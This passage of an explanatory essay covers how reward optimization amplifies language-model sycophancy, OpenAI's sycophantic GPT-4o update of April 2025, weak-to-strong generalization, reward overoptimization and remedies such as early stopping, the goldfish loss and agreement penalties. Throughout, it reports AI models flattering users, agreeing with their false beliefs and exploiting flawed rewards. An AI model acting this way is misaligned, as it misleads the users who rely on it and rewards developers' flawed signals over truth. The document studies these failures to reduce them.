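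Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with a false belief and the other 70% correct it. Agreement scores 1.0 and correction scores 0.5. At β = 2, the weights are e² = 7.39 for agreement and e¹ = 2.72 for correction. Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) = 0.98. The share of answers that agree rises by 0.98/4.12, or 24 percentage points, to 54%. At β = 10, that share is 98%.

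If the scores are reversed, the same optimization nearly eliminates sycophancy. The last column of the table assumes that agreement scores higher on 35% of prompts and correction on the other 65%.

| β | Share agreeing if agreement scores higher | Share agreeing if correction scores higher | Average over the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 28% |
| 5 | 84% | 3% | 32% |
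| 10 | 98% | 0.3% | 35% |

The average barely changes, although behavior on individual prompts changes a lot. Stopping at β = 2 avoids much of the harm on prompts with a bad reward, but on the other prompts the model then agrees with false beliefs 14% of the time instead of 0.3%. No single stopping point is best for both kinds of prompt.

The base model's confidence gives some protection. If it agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the biased reward raises this to 2.7% at β = 2. At β = 10, the rate of agreement rises to 60%, so a knowledgeable base model is not enough when optimization is strong.

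### Tests of the theory

Shapira and colleagues checked how often publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The rate was similar across reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

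They then sampled N answers to each prompt from an ordinary instruction-trained model and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger N made the chosen answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. The scores therefore predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, even though they came from a different model's answers.

A similar theorem describes this selection method exactly. If 30% of answers agree with the user and all of them outscore the corrections, the highest-scoring of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections, so it agrees 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If all the corrections score higher, it agrees only when all four answers agree, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴).

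The theorem about training applies less directly. It assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training may stop early or change behavior on prompts it never included. Shapira and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry formula does not fit the raters, B must exceed a margin to guarantee that agreement scores higher. If all the preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is wrong by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. Raters would have to prefer agreement about 56% of the time to exceed it. The researchers compared one model before and after reinforcement learning, and it was more sycophantic afterward, as the theory allows. They did not test their proposed remedy, a penalty on agreement.

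Earlier experiments at Anthropic also found effects in both directions. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on arguments that users said they liked. The same reward model can therefore reduce or increase a form of sycophancy, depending on how it is used.

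Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model's limits by prompting a model to defend 266 misconceptions and choosing the best of 4,096 attempts at each. The Claude 2 reward model scored these defenses above brief corrections 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the defenses, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the defense higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure exaggerates the problem because it compares heavily optimized answers with plain ones, but a capable model produces heavily optimized answers when it trains against such a reward.

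### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

On average, human raters have a fairly weak preference for answers that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public rating data using 23 features, then used them to predict which answer the raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Still, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

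*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated justified agreement from sycophancy. In the same Anthropic data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right, so raters had good reason to prefer agreement.

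The datasets differed most when users were mistaken. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preferred answers were more agreeable than the rejected ones by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Developers can therefore change the reward optimum by choosing whose ratings to use and how to collect them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But a weak preference can have a large effect after strong optimization. Excluding ties, raters in the Anthropic data chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.35. If the same gap applied to agreeing with false beliefs, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 94% of the time at β = 10.

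An AI judge can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to cause this. When they chose values at random, sycophancy rose in some runs and fell in others.

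### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

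OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

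This fits the theory well, because thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias in that situation. The episode also shows that a reward can restrain sycophancy, since the model became more sycophantic when the original signal lost influence. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings, so its account does not establish how much of the change those ratings caused.

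OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. A small group of users tried the model and liked it, and it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor check on a reward that already measures what users like, because a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on both.

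OpenAI added that memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a general effect in tests of 14 models with 3,298 messages from invented users. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. Earlier conversations with a different user also raised it, while a long unrelated text lowered it slightly. These changes occurred without further training, so a developer who tests a model only on isolated questions may underestimate its sycophancy.

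### Which stage of training adds the most?

Preference training (training on human or AI comparisons of answers) may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each training stage. One test challenged correct answers, another checked whether the model sided with a user's opinion, and a third looked for advice that protected the user's self-image. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

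| Test | Model | Base model | After training on example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Challenged answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Challenged answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
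| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This result is consistent with the covariance theorem, which predicts increases on some prompts and decreases on others, but it shows that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase in sycophancy on opinions came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which does not reward approval.

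Other researchers find that base models resist pressure much better than released models. When Yao and colleagues responded to models' answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," most base models gave up no more than about 20% of their correct answers, even loosely held ones. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) likewise reports that misleading hints generally sway base models much less.

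The type of challenge probably explains part of the difference. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, while a bare "Are you sure?" gives no reason to change the answer. When Yao and colleagues had the user name a different answer instead, the Llama base model that Tülu 3 was built from switched about half the time. Base models also produce more malformed answers in conversation, which makes them harder to grade.

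Both studies found that training on example answers can make a model sycophantic before any preference training. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Tülu 3 gave way to a bare objection most often after training on example answers. Preference training then reduced the problem in Tülu 3 but made it worse in OLMo 2. Yang and colleagues estimate that their three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, and the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy all consisted of example answers.

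Those example answers may also reflect raters' preferences. Yang and colleagues note that larger commercial models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote many of them. A new model could therefore learn sycophancy by imitating an older one, even if nobody rated the new model's answers. Because the companies do not publish their full training methods, Yang and colleagues could not measure how much of the sycophancy arose this way.

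## Can developers find the stopping point without the right answers?

Stopping early can keep a model from copying its supervisor's mistakes or exploiting its reward, but only if developers know when to stop. As the knuckle example showed, the usual check on held-out examples fails if their labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels. Researchers have studied this problem by keeping known right answers out of training, so they can see what a developer without those answers would miss.

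### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, asked what happens when a supervisor knows less than the model it trains. They used a small model as a stand-in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Each experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels.
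2. The supervisor labeled new examples, making some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling on what the student could have achieved.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half the gap. A student that copies every label is also right 60% of the time, so it recovers none of the gap.

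Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better varied by task. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This last result is the most worrying, because developers train reward models on that task.

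### How quickly students copy mistakes

With unlimited labels from the supervisor, the student would reach its lowest loss by predicting every label, including the wrong ones, and would recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues trained on limited data for only a few passes. Even so, on the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors often improved and then got worse well before finishing the first pass. They had not yet seen any example twice, so they must have been learning how the supervisor tends to err rather than memorizing examples.

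The student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often clearly higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which supports the same conclusion. If a supervisor is right on 80% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must share at least a quarter of the supervisor's mistakes.

To see how much better timing could help, Burns and colleagues stopped training at the step where the student did best on the true labels. On the preference task, this recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap. On the language tasks, it recovered 15 points more than training to the end and 10 points more than choosing the stopping point with the supervisor's labels. In the example above, 15 points of the gap equal 4.5 points of accuracy. The gains may be slightly overstated, since the best of many noisy measurements is often high partly by chance.

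Burns and colleagues called this "cheating" because a developer in the situation they were simulating would not have the true labels. The supervisor's own labels are a poor substitute in a validation set because they favor a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a student that is always right agrees with 80% of the supervisor's labels, while one that copies the supervisor exactly agrees with all of them.

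A small number of reliable answers would help a great deal. With 400, developers could measure an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of two percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large decline. They can often pay experts for that many answers, but not when the work is beyond any expert's ability to check, which is the case the experiment was meant to represent.

### Why larger students copied less

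Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes and Burns and colleagues did not stop their training early. If training reliably approached its optimum, the larger students should have agreed more. This may be because pretrained models cannot easily learn a smaller model's errors from a limited amount of fine-tuning data. In some initial experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. Adding a loss term that reinforced students' own confident answers also reduced copying.

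Burns and colleagues doubted that this result would carry over to human supervisors. A language model learns to predict people from an enormous amount of human text, but its pretraining does little to teach it how a particular small model behaves. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for it to copy than a small model's, which would make the human simulator a more likely outcome than these experiments suggest. They also suspected that their tasks were too easy, because the students' pretraining text already showed people doing them well, whereas a future model may have to do things that no person has demonstrated.

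### Why stopping early can beat the supervisor

A simple mathematical model shows how a student can learn more truth than error from the same labels. Marko Medvedev and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) extended it. The supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. The supervisor has few neurons and fits the truth as well as its size allows. The student has unlimited neurons, starts with an output of zero, and trains on the supervisor's labels for every possible input.

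Like the image generators, the student learns broad patterns quickly and fine detail slowly. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of a pattern with learning speed s. The supervisor's errors are mostly in the fine detail near the limit of what the supervisor can represent, so the student copies them late.

Let the true function have an average square of 1, and let L be the supervisor's squared error. A small network's best fit is uncorrelated with the part of the true function it misses, so the supervisor's labels equal (1 − L) times the true function plus an unrelated error with an average square of L(1 − L). Suppose L is 0.1, and the student learns the true function at speed 1 and the unrelated error at speed 0.01.

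| Training time | Squared difference from the supervisor's labels | Squared difference from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.000004 | 0.099 |

At time 7 the student has about a ninth of its supervisor's error. By time 500 it has lost nearly all of that advantage. The middle column falls throughout, so a developer who could see only that column would have no reason to stop at 7. But the timing doesn't need to be exact, because stopping anywhere between about 2 and 110 leaves the student with at most half the supervisor's error.

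The lowest error in the table is close to 0.01, which is L². Medvedev and colleagues proved that no stopping time can do better than L² in this model. Oliveira and Paquette found that a well-chosen time achieves an improvement of that order when the truth consists of patterns of equal complexity. Their proof relies on an approximation for random networks that they checked by simulation. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes the same effect in linear regression, where a student that stops training early can filter out its supervisor's noise.

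### When no single stopping time is best

Most tasks mix simple and complicated patterns, which a student learns at different speeds. Oliveira and Paquette analyzed a case where the correct answers combine one main pattern with a very small amount of a finer one. The supervisor can learn both, and either one alone would allow the full improvement to L². When they are mixed, by the time the student learns the finer pattern, it has also copied the supervisor's fine-grained errors about the main one.

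In this example, the supervisor's error is proportional to 1/d³, where d is the number of input dimensions. The full improvement would reduce the student's error to about 1/d⁶, but no stopping time gets it below about 1/d⁵. With 100 dimensions and ignoring constant factors, the supervisor's error is one in a million. The best student's error is one in 10 billion, which is 10,000 times smaller, but the full improvement would bring it to one in a trillion. Oliveira and Paquette also proved that, as long as the supervisor can learn every part of the truth, a range of stopping times gives a large improvement whatever the mixture.

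The problem is more serious when the supervisor cannot represent a pattern at all, as in another of their examples, where it misses a small, fine pattern. Stopping early removes the student's error on everything else, but the student still lacks that pattern, so its error is at best a constant fraction of the supervisor's. By the same reasoning, stopping at the right time could help a model avoid copying human slips, but it could not teach the model something its human supervisors never understood. A pretrained language model may already have learned such things, whereas the student in this mathematical model starts from zero.

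### When the student can fit every label

Stopping early is not always necessary. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies artificial images that contain easy clues, hard clues and random noise. The supervisor cannot use the hard clues, so it can only guess when an image has no easy ones. But it correctly labels images that contain both kinds, and the student learns the hard clues from those.

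They proved that when data is scarce relative to the noise, the student can fit every label, including the wrong ones, and still make almost no errors on new images. It memorizes the wrong labels through the noise in each image, much as the cat-and-dog model used a separate input for each photograph. Below a certain number of images, the student never learns the hard clues properly and does about as badly as its supervisor. Wu and Sahai found a similar split in another simplified model, where a student that fits all its labels exactly either generalizes well or guesses at random.

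With abundant data, the timing matters again. Oh and colleagues proved that at an early stage of training, the student gives the true answer for every training image, including those the supervisor labeled wrongly. They did not prove what happens later, but they observed it in an experiment with a supervisor that was 85.1% accurate:

| Images labeled by the supervisor | Result for the student |
|---|---|
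| 75 | Fits every label but does about as well as the supervisor on new images |
| 2,000 | Ends up better than the supervisor without early stopping |
| 20,000 | Becomes almost perfect early on, then gets worse |

They attribute the decline to the wrongly labeled images. Once the student has learned the clues, the correctly labeled images have almost no loss left, so the wrongly labeled ones dominate the gradient and push the student to unlearn the hard clues.

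The same pattern appeared faintly in a test with altered pictures of handwritten digits. The student was 1.4 points worse than its supervisor with 500 labels, about 2 points better with 1,500 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so they add little to the proof. In practice, a developer would have to know which of the three cases applies, and could not tell from the supervisor's labels alone.

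### Drift back to the supervisor's level

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit that holds for classifiers in general. If D is the KL divergence between the supervisor's predictions and the student's, and C is a constant, then

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C√D

The student can therefore be much better than its supervisor only if the two disagree a lot, but training minimizes their disagreement, D. Each time training cuts D to a quarter, the largest possible improvement halves. But disagreement does not guarantee improvement, because the student's error can also be up to C√D higher than the supervisor's.

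*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the drift in simulations of 2,000 training steps. Students that began with good enough knowledge of the task quickly reached a lower error than their supervisor, but their error then slowly rose back toward the supervisor's level. Students that began with poor knowledge of the task never beat their supervisor. The study also tested 471 saved versions of two language models from different points in pretraining, and the earliest versions failed to beat their supervisors. It trained each version for only one pass over the labels, to limit overfitting, so those runs do not show whether language models drift back in the same way.

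Long training on a supervisor's labels might also damage a student's other abilities. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved that a two-layer student network can learn its new task without forgetting what it knew about others, if the other tasks have enough neurons. They offer this as a justification for early stopping, but the proof covers only the model after a chosen number of steps. It does not show that further training would make the model forget.

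Some researchers try to remove wrong labels so that it matters less when training stops. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a supervisor model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. They trained a student model on these, had it answer the discarded questions, kept its consistent answers and trained again on both sets. With Llama 3 8B supervising the 70B model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.2% to 80.3% after the first round and 81.5% after the second. On harder competition problems, it rose from 18.2% to 34.0% and then 35.2%.

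This method replaces one unknown setting with another. A stricter filter gave more accurate labels but left an easier set of questions, and beyond some point the student got worse. The best results come from the best of several filter settings, which a developer could not have identified without true answers. Checking for consistency also does not reveal a mistake that the supervisor makes every time.

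### How far can developers optimize a reward?

A reward model raises the same problem, since its score keeps rising after the answers start to get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings cost too much for an experiment of this size, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

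They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and its starting point. Two formulas fit the gold reward R well:

- R = d(α − βd) when the language model writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest score
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements, and this β is unrelated to the optimization pressure written as β earlier. Roughly, α measures how fast the true reward rises at first, and β measures how fast the reward model's errors offset that rise.

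The first formula peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which is at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. The table also shows a less accurate reward model, with β = 0.2.

| d | KL divergence in nats | True reward if β = 0.1 | True reward if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 0 |
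| 7 | 49 | 2.1 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | −10 |

If developers know β, they don't have to stop at a precise point. With β = 0.1, stopping anywhere from d = 4 to d = 6 gives at least 96% of the highest reward. A wrong guess about β reduces the reward much more. A developer who assumed 0.1 and stopped at d = 5 would have gained nothing if the real value was 0.2.

Developers could in principle estimate β from early measurements of the true reward, but the two cases look similar at first. At d = 1 they differ by only 0.1, a tenth of the typical spread in quality between answers. Even if developers knew α, they would need ratings of about 400 separate answers for that difference to be twice its standard error.

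Gao and colleagues found regularities that make the peak easier to predict. The constants in their formulas changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. They chose the first formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The peak came at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Training reward models on more comparisons led to higher true rewards and less over-optimization, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

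A stopping point found for one method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than choosing among n answers, both to improve the model and to over-optimize it. The reward peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to zero in the formula for reinforcement learning, and at 50% in the formula for choosing among n answers. The experiments also support the earlier point that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, though this result may depend on the training settings.

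*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's judgments stood in for the true reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Developers therefore cannot avoid over-optimization just by leaving out the reward model.

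### Setting the limit from the amount of data

The number of comparisons used to train a reward model is something developers always know. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use it to set the limit on KL divergence. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL limit and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then no method can gain more than

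σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the braces limits how selective the model can be, and the second limits how much the comparisons reveal about which answers to select. Raising K above the second term cannot increase this maximum, and it makes it easier for the model to exploit the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log(pM).

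Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, extra data raises the maximum gain slowly. If p were 1, a thousand comparisons would support a limit of about 7.6 nats and a maximum gain of 3.9σ. A million comparisons would support 14.5 nats and 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only 38%.

They tested the predicted shape with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fit better than the alternatives they tried. It also held when they added random errors to the comparisons.

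A developer can therefore learn from M how fast to raise the limit, but still has to find the limit itself by experiment, because nobody can observe p directly. The rule also assumes that the raters are right on average. In this experiment and in Gao's, the gold model supplied both the training comparisons and the final evaluation, so the reward model's errors could come only from limited data, random mistakes or its smaller size. If human raters consistently prefer flattery, collecting more comparisons does not reduce that bias, but a developer following the rule would still optimize harder.

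### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), look for a stopping point that is safe even when the reward is biased. They start from a geometric explanation of over-optimization, which Aouad and colleagues summarize. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its average reward rises fastest. Training on an imperfect reward moves the policy in that reward's direction until it reaches a face of the solid. After that, the policy can raise the training reward only by moving along the face, which may lower the true reward.

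This picture leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose developers do not know the true reward but are confident that its direction is within an angle θ of the training reward's. If a step makes an angle a with the training reward's direction, the training reward changes in proportion to cos a, and the true reward changes by at least cos(a + θ) on the same scale. With θ = 40°:

| Angle between the step and the training reward | Change in training reward | Worst possible change in true reward |
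|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 30° | +0.87 | +0.34 |
| 60° | +0.50 | −0.17 |

Every step is safe as long as a is below 90° − θ, which is 50° here. Developers can measure a without knowing the true reward, so they can stop as soon as it passes that value, even though the training reward is still rising.

The guarantee depends on the estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger than developers think, a step that looks safe may do harm. If they choose a cautious value and the real angle is small, they stop too soon and miss further improvements. They can estimate θ by comparing the two rewards on cases that people can judge reliably, but the angle may be different on harder cases. The rule is also easiest to apply to small problems. A language model can give so many different answers that developers cannot list how often it gives each one, so they would have to approximate the angle a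 as well.

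## Does changing the objective remove the unwanted optimum?

Developers who cannot tell when to stop training can instead change the data, the loss or the reward to bring the optimum closer to the behavior they want. Some of these changes move the optimum, but others only make training less likely to reach it.

### Removing or labeling bad text

If developers remove bad text, the population optimum matches the text that remains. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the knuckle texts that make the false claim and mistakenly removes 10% of those that deny it. The best predictor then makes the false claim 14% of the time instead of 60%. To get below 14%, developers need a better filter, because more training only brings the model closer to that figure.

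Removing duplicates mainly reduces recitation. It reduces errors only if they spread by copying. If the six false texts about knuckles were copies of one article, removing the extra copies would lower the false claim's share from 60% to 20%. If six people wrote them independently, the share would not change.

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorization, but notes that many web texts exist in slightly different versions. A news article may appear on dozens of sites with different headers and advertisements, so a search for exact copies will miss most of them. Removing duplicates also makes a model worse at recalling text that users want word for word, such as statutes.

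Developers can also keep the bad text and label it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) mentions a 2023 method by Tomasz Korbak and others, who used special tokens to tag training documents as good or bad. After training, developers put the "good" tag at the start of each prompt. If the labels are as accurate as the filter above, the best predictor makes the false claim 14% of the time after the "good" tag and 93% of the time after the "bad" tag. If the labeler believed the myth, these percentages would be reversed.

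With the "good" tag, the optimum is therefore the same as with filtering, but the model can also learn vocabulary and facts from the bad texts. However, the model still contains the bad behavior, and something other than the tag may bring it out. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a 2026 successor that ties unwanted behavior to a "quarantine" token, and notes that nearby cues in the text can reactivate the token.

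### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans and colleagues propose the goldfish loss, which ignores a fixed selection of tokens:

L = −(1/|G|) · Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Gᵢ is 1 if the loss includes token xᵢ and 0 if it excludes it, and |G| is the number of included tokens. On average, the loss excludes one token in k. The model still uses the excluded tokens as context for later ones, but it never learns to predict them in that passage.

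Under the ordinary loss, the optimum on a repeated passage is to recite it. The goldfish loss ignores some of the tokens, so reciting those tokens doesn't lower the loss. The model has to guess them from its general knowledge of language, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original text. Suppose a model gives each memorized token a probability of 99.9% and guesses each ignored token correctly 95% of the time. If the loss ignores one token in three, the chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77% to 1%. The chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%, so the model can still often recite short phrases.

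The loss must ignore the same tokens each time a passage appears. If it picked them at random, each token would count in most of the copies, and the optimum would again be to recite the passage. Hans and colleagues therefore apply a hash function, which turns the preceding tokens into a fixed but random-looking number, and ignore the next token if that number is below 1/k. Because the choice depends only on the preceding tokens, extra copies of the passage never train the model to predict the ignored token. If the hash uses only seven preceding tokens, though, a model might never learn the last word of "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power."

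Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them under the ordinary loss and none under the goldfish loss with k = 4. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 Wikipedia passages, repeated 50 times each, into 20 billion tokens of other text. A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with the goldfish loss at k = 3 or 4 reproduced little more of the passages than a model that had never seen them.

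The method also works on a somewhat larger model. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) scored the overlap between a model's output and the original text, where 1 is a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages, while one trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish loss excluded only 2% of tokens, and the model trained with it did about as well as the other on standard tests of ability.

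The main drawback is that training requires more data. With k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. The protection is also incomplete. An attacker who searches through many possible continuations can recover more text when k is larger, and near-duplicates can leak a passage if the loss ignores different tokens in each version. Hans and colleagues could still often tell whether a passage had been in the training data.

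The goldfish loss does little to prevent common errors. People state the knuckle myth in many different ways, so the words before the false claim vary, and the claim usually counts toward the loss.

### Letting a student disagree with its supervisor

Burns and colleagues, who trained strong student models on weak supervisors' labels, added a term to the loss that rewards a student for trusting its own answers:

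L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is cross-entropy, f is the probability the student gives to "yes," and w is the supervisor's label. The student's own answer, f̂, is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much that answer counts in the objective. For the largest students with the smallest supervisors, training with this objective raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

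Suppose the right answer is "yes," the supervisor's label is "no," α is 0.75 and the threshold is 50%. If f, the student's probability of "yes," starts above 50%, the student's own rounded answer is "yes," and training moves f to 75%, where the two terms balance. If f starts below 50%, both terms push it toward zero. A student that already favors the right answer can therefore keep it despite the wrong label.

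But copying the supervisor is still the optimum, because a student that copies the wrong label has a loss of zero on this question, while the student that stays at 75% has a loss of 0.56 nats. The added term creates a second local minimum, and gradient descent can stay there because it takes small steps. When the supervisor is certain, this second minimum exists only if α is above 0.5.

The method relies on the student having better judgment than its supervisor. If the student is confidently wrong and the supervisor is right, the same term helps preserve the student's mistake.

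### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change to a reward that keeps reinforcement learning from making a model more sycophantic. They subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

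λ = max{0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the earlier example, agreement scored 1.0, correction scored 0.5, and 30% of the base model's answers agreed. The formula gives λ = 0.5, which makes the two scores equal. At β = 5, the trained model then agrees 30% of the time instead of 84%. If corrections already score higher, λ is zero and the reward doesn't change.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the new optimum has the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary one among all policies that agree no more often than the base model. The new optimum can still be sycophantic. If the base model agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, the trained model will too.

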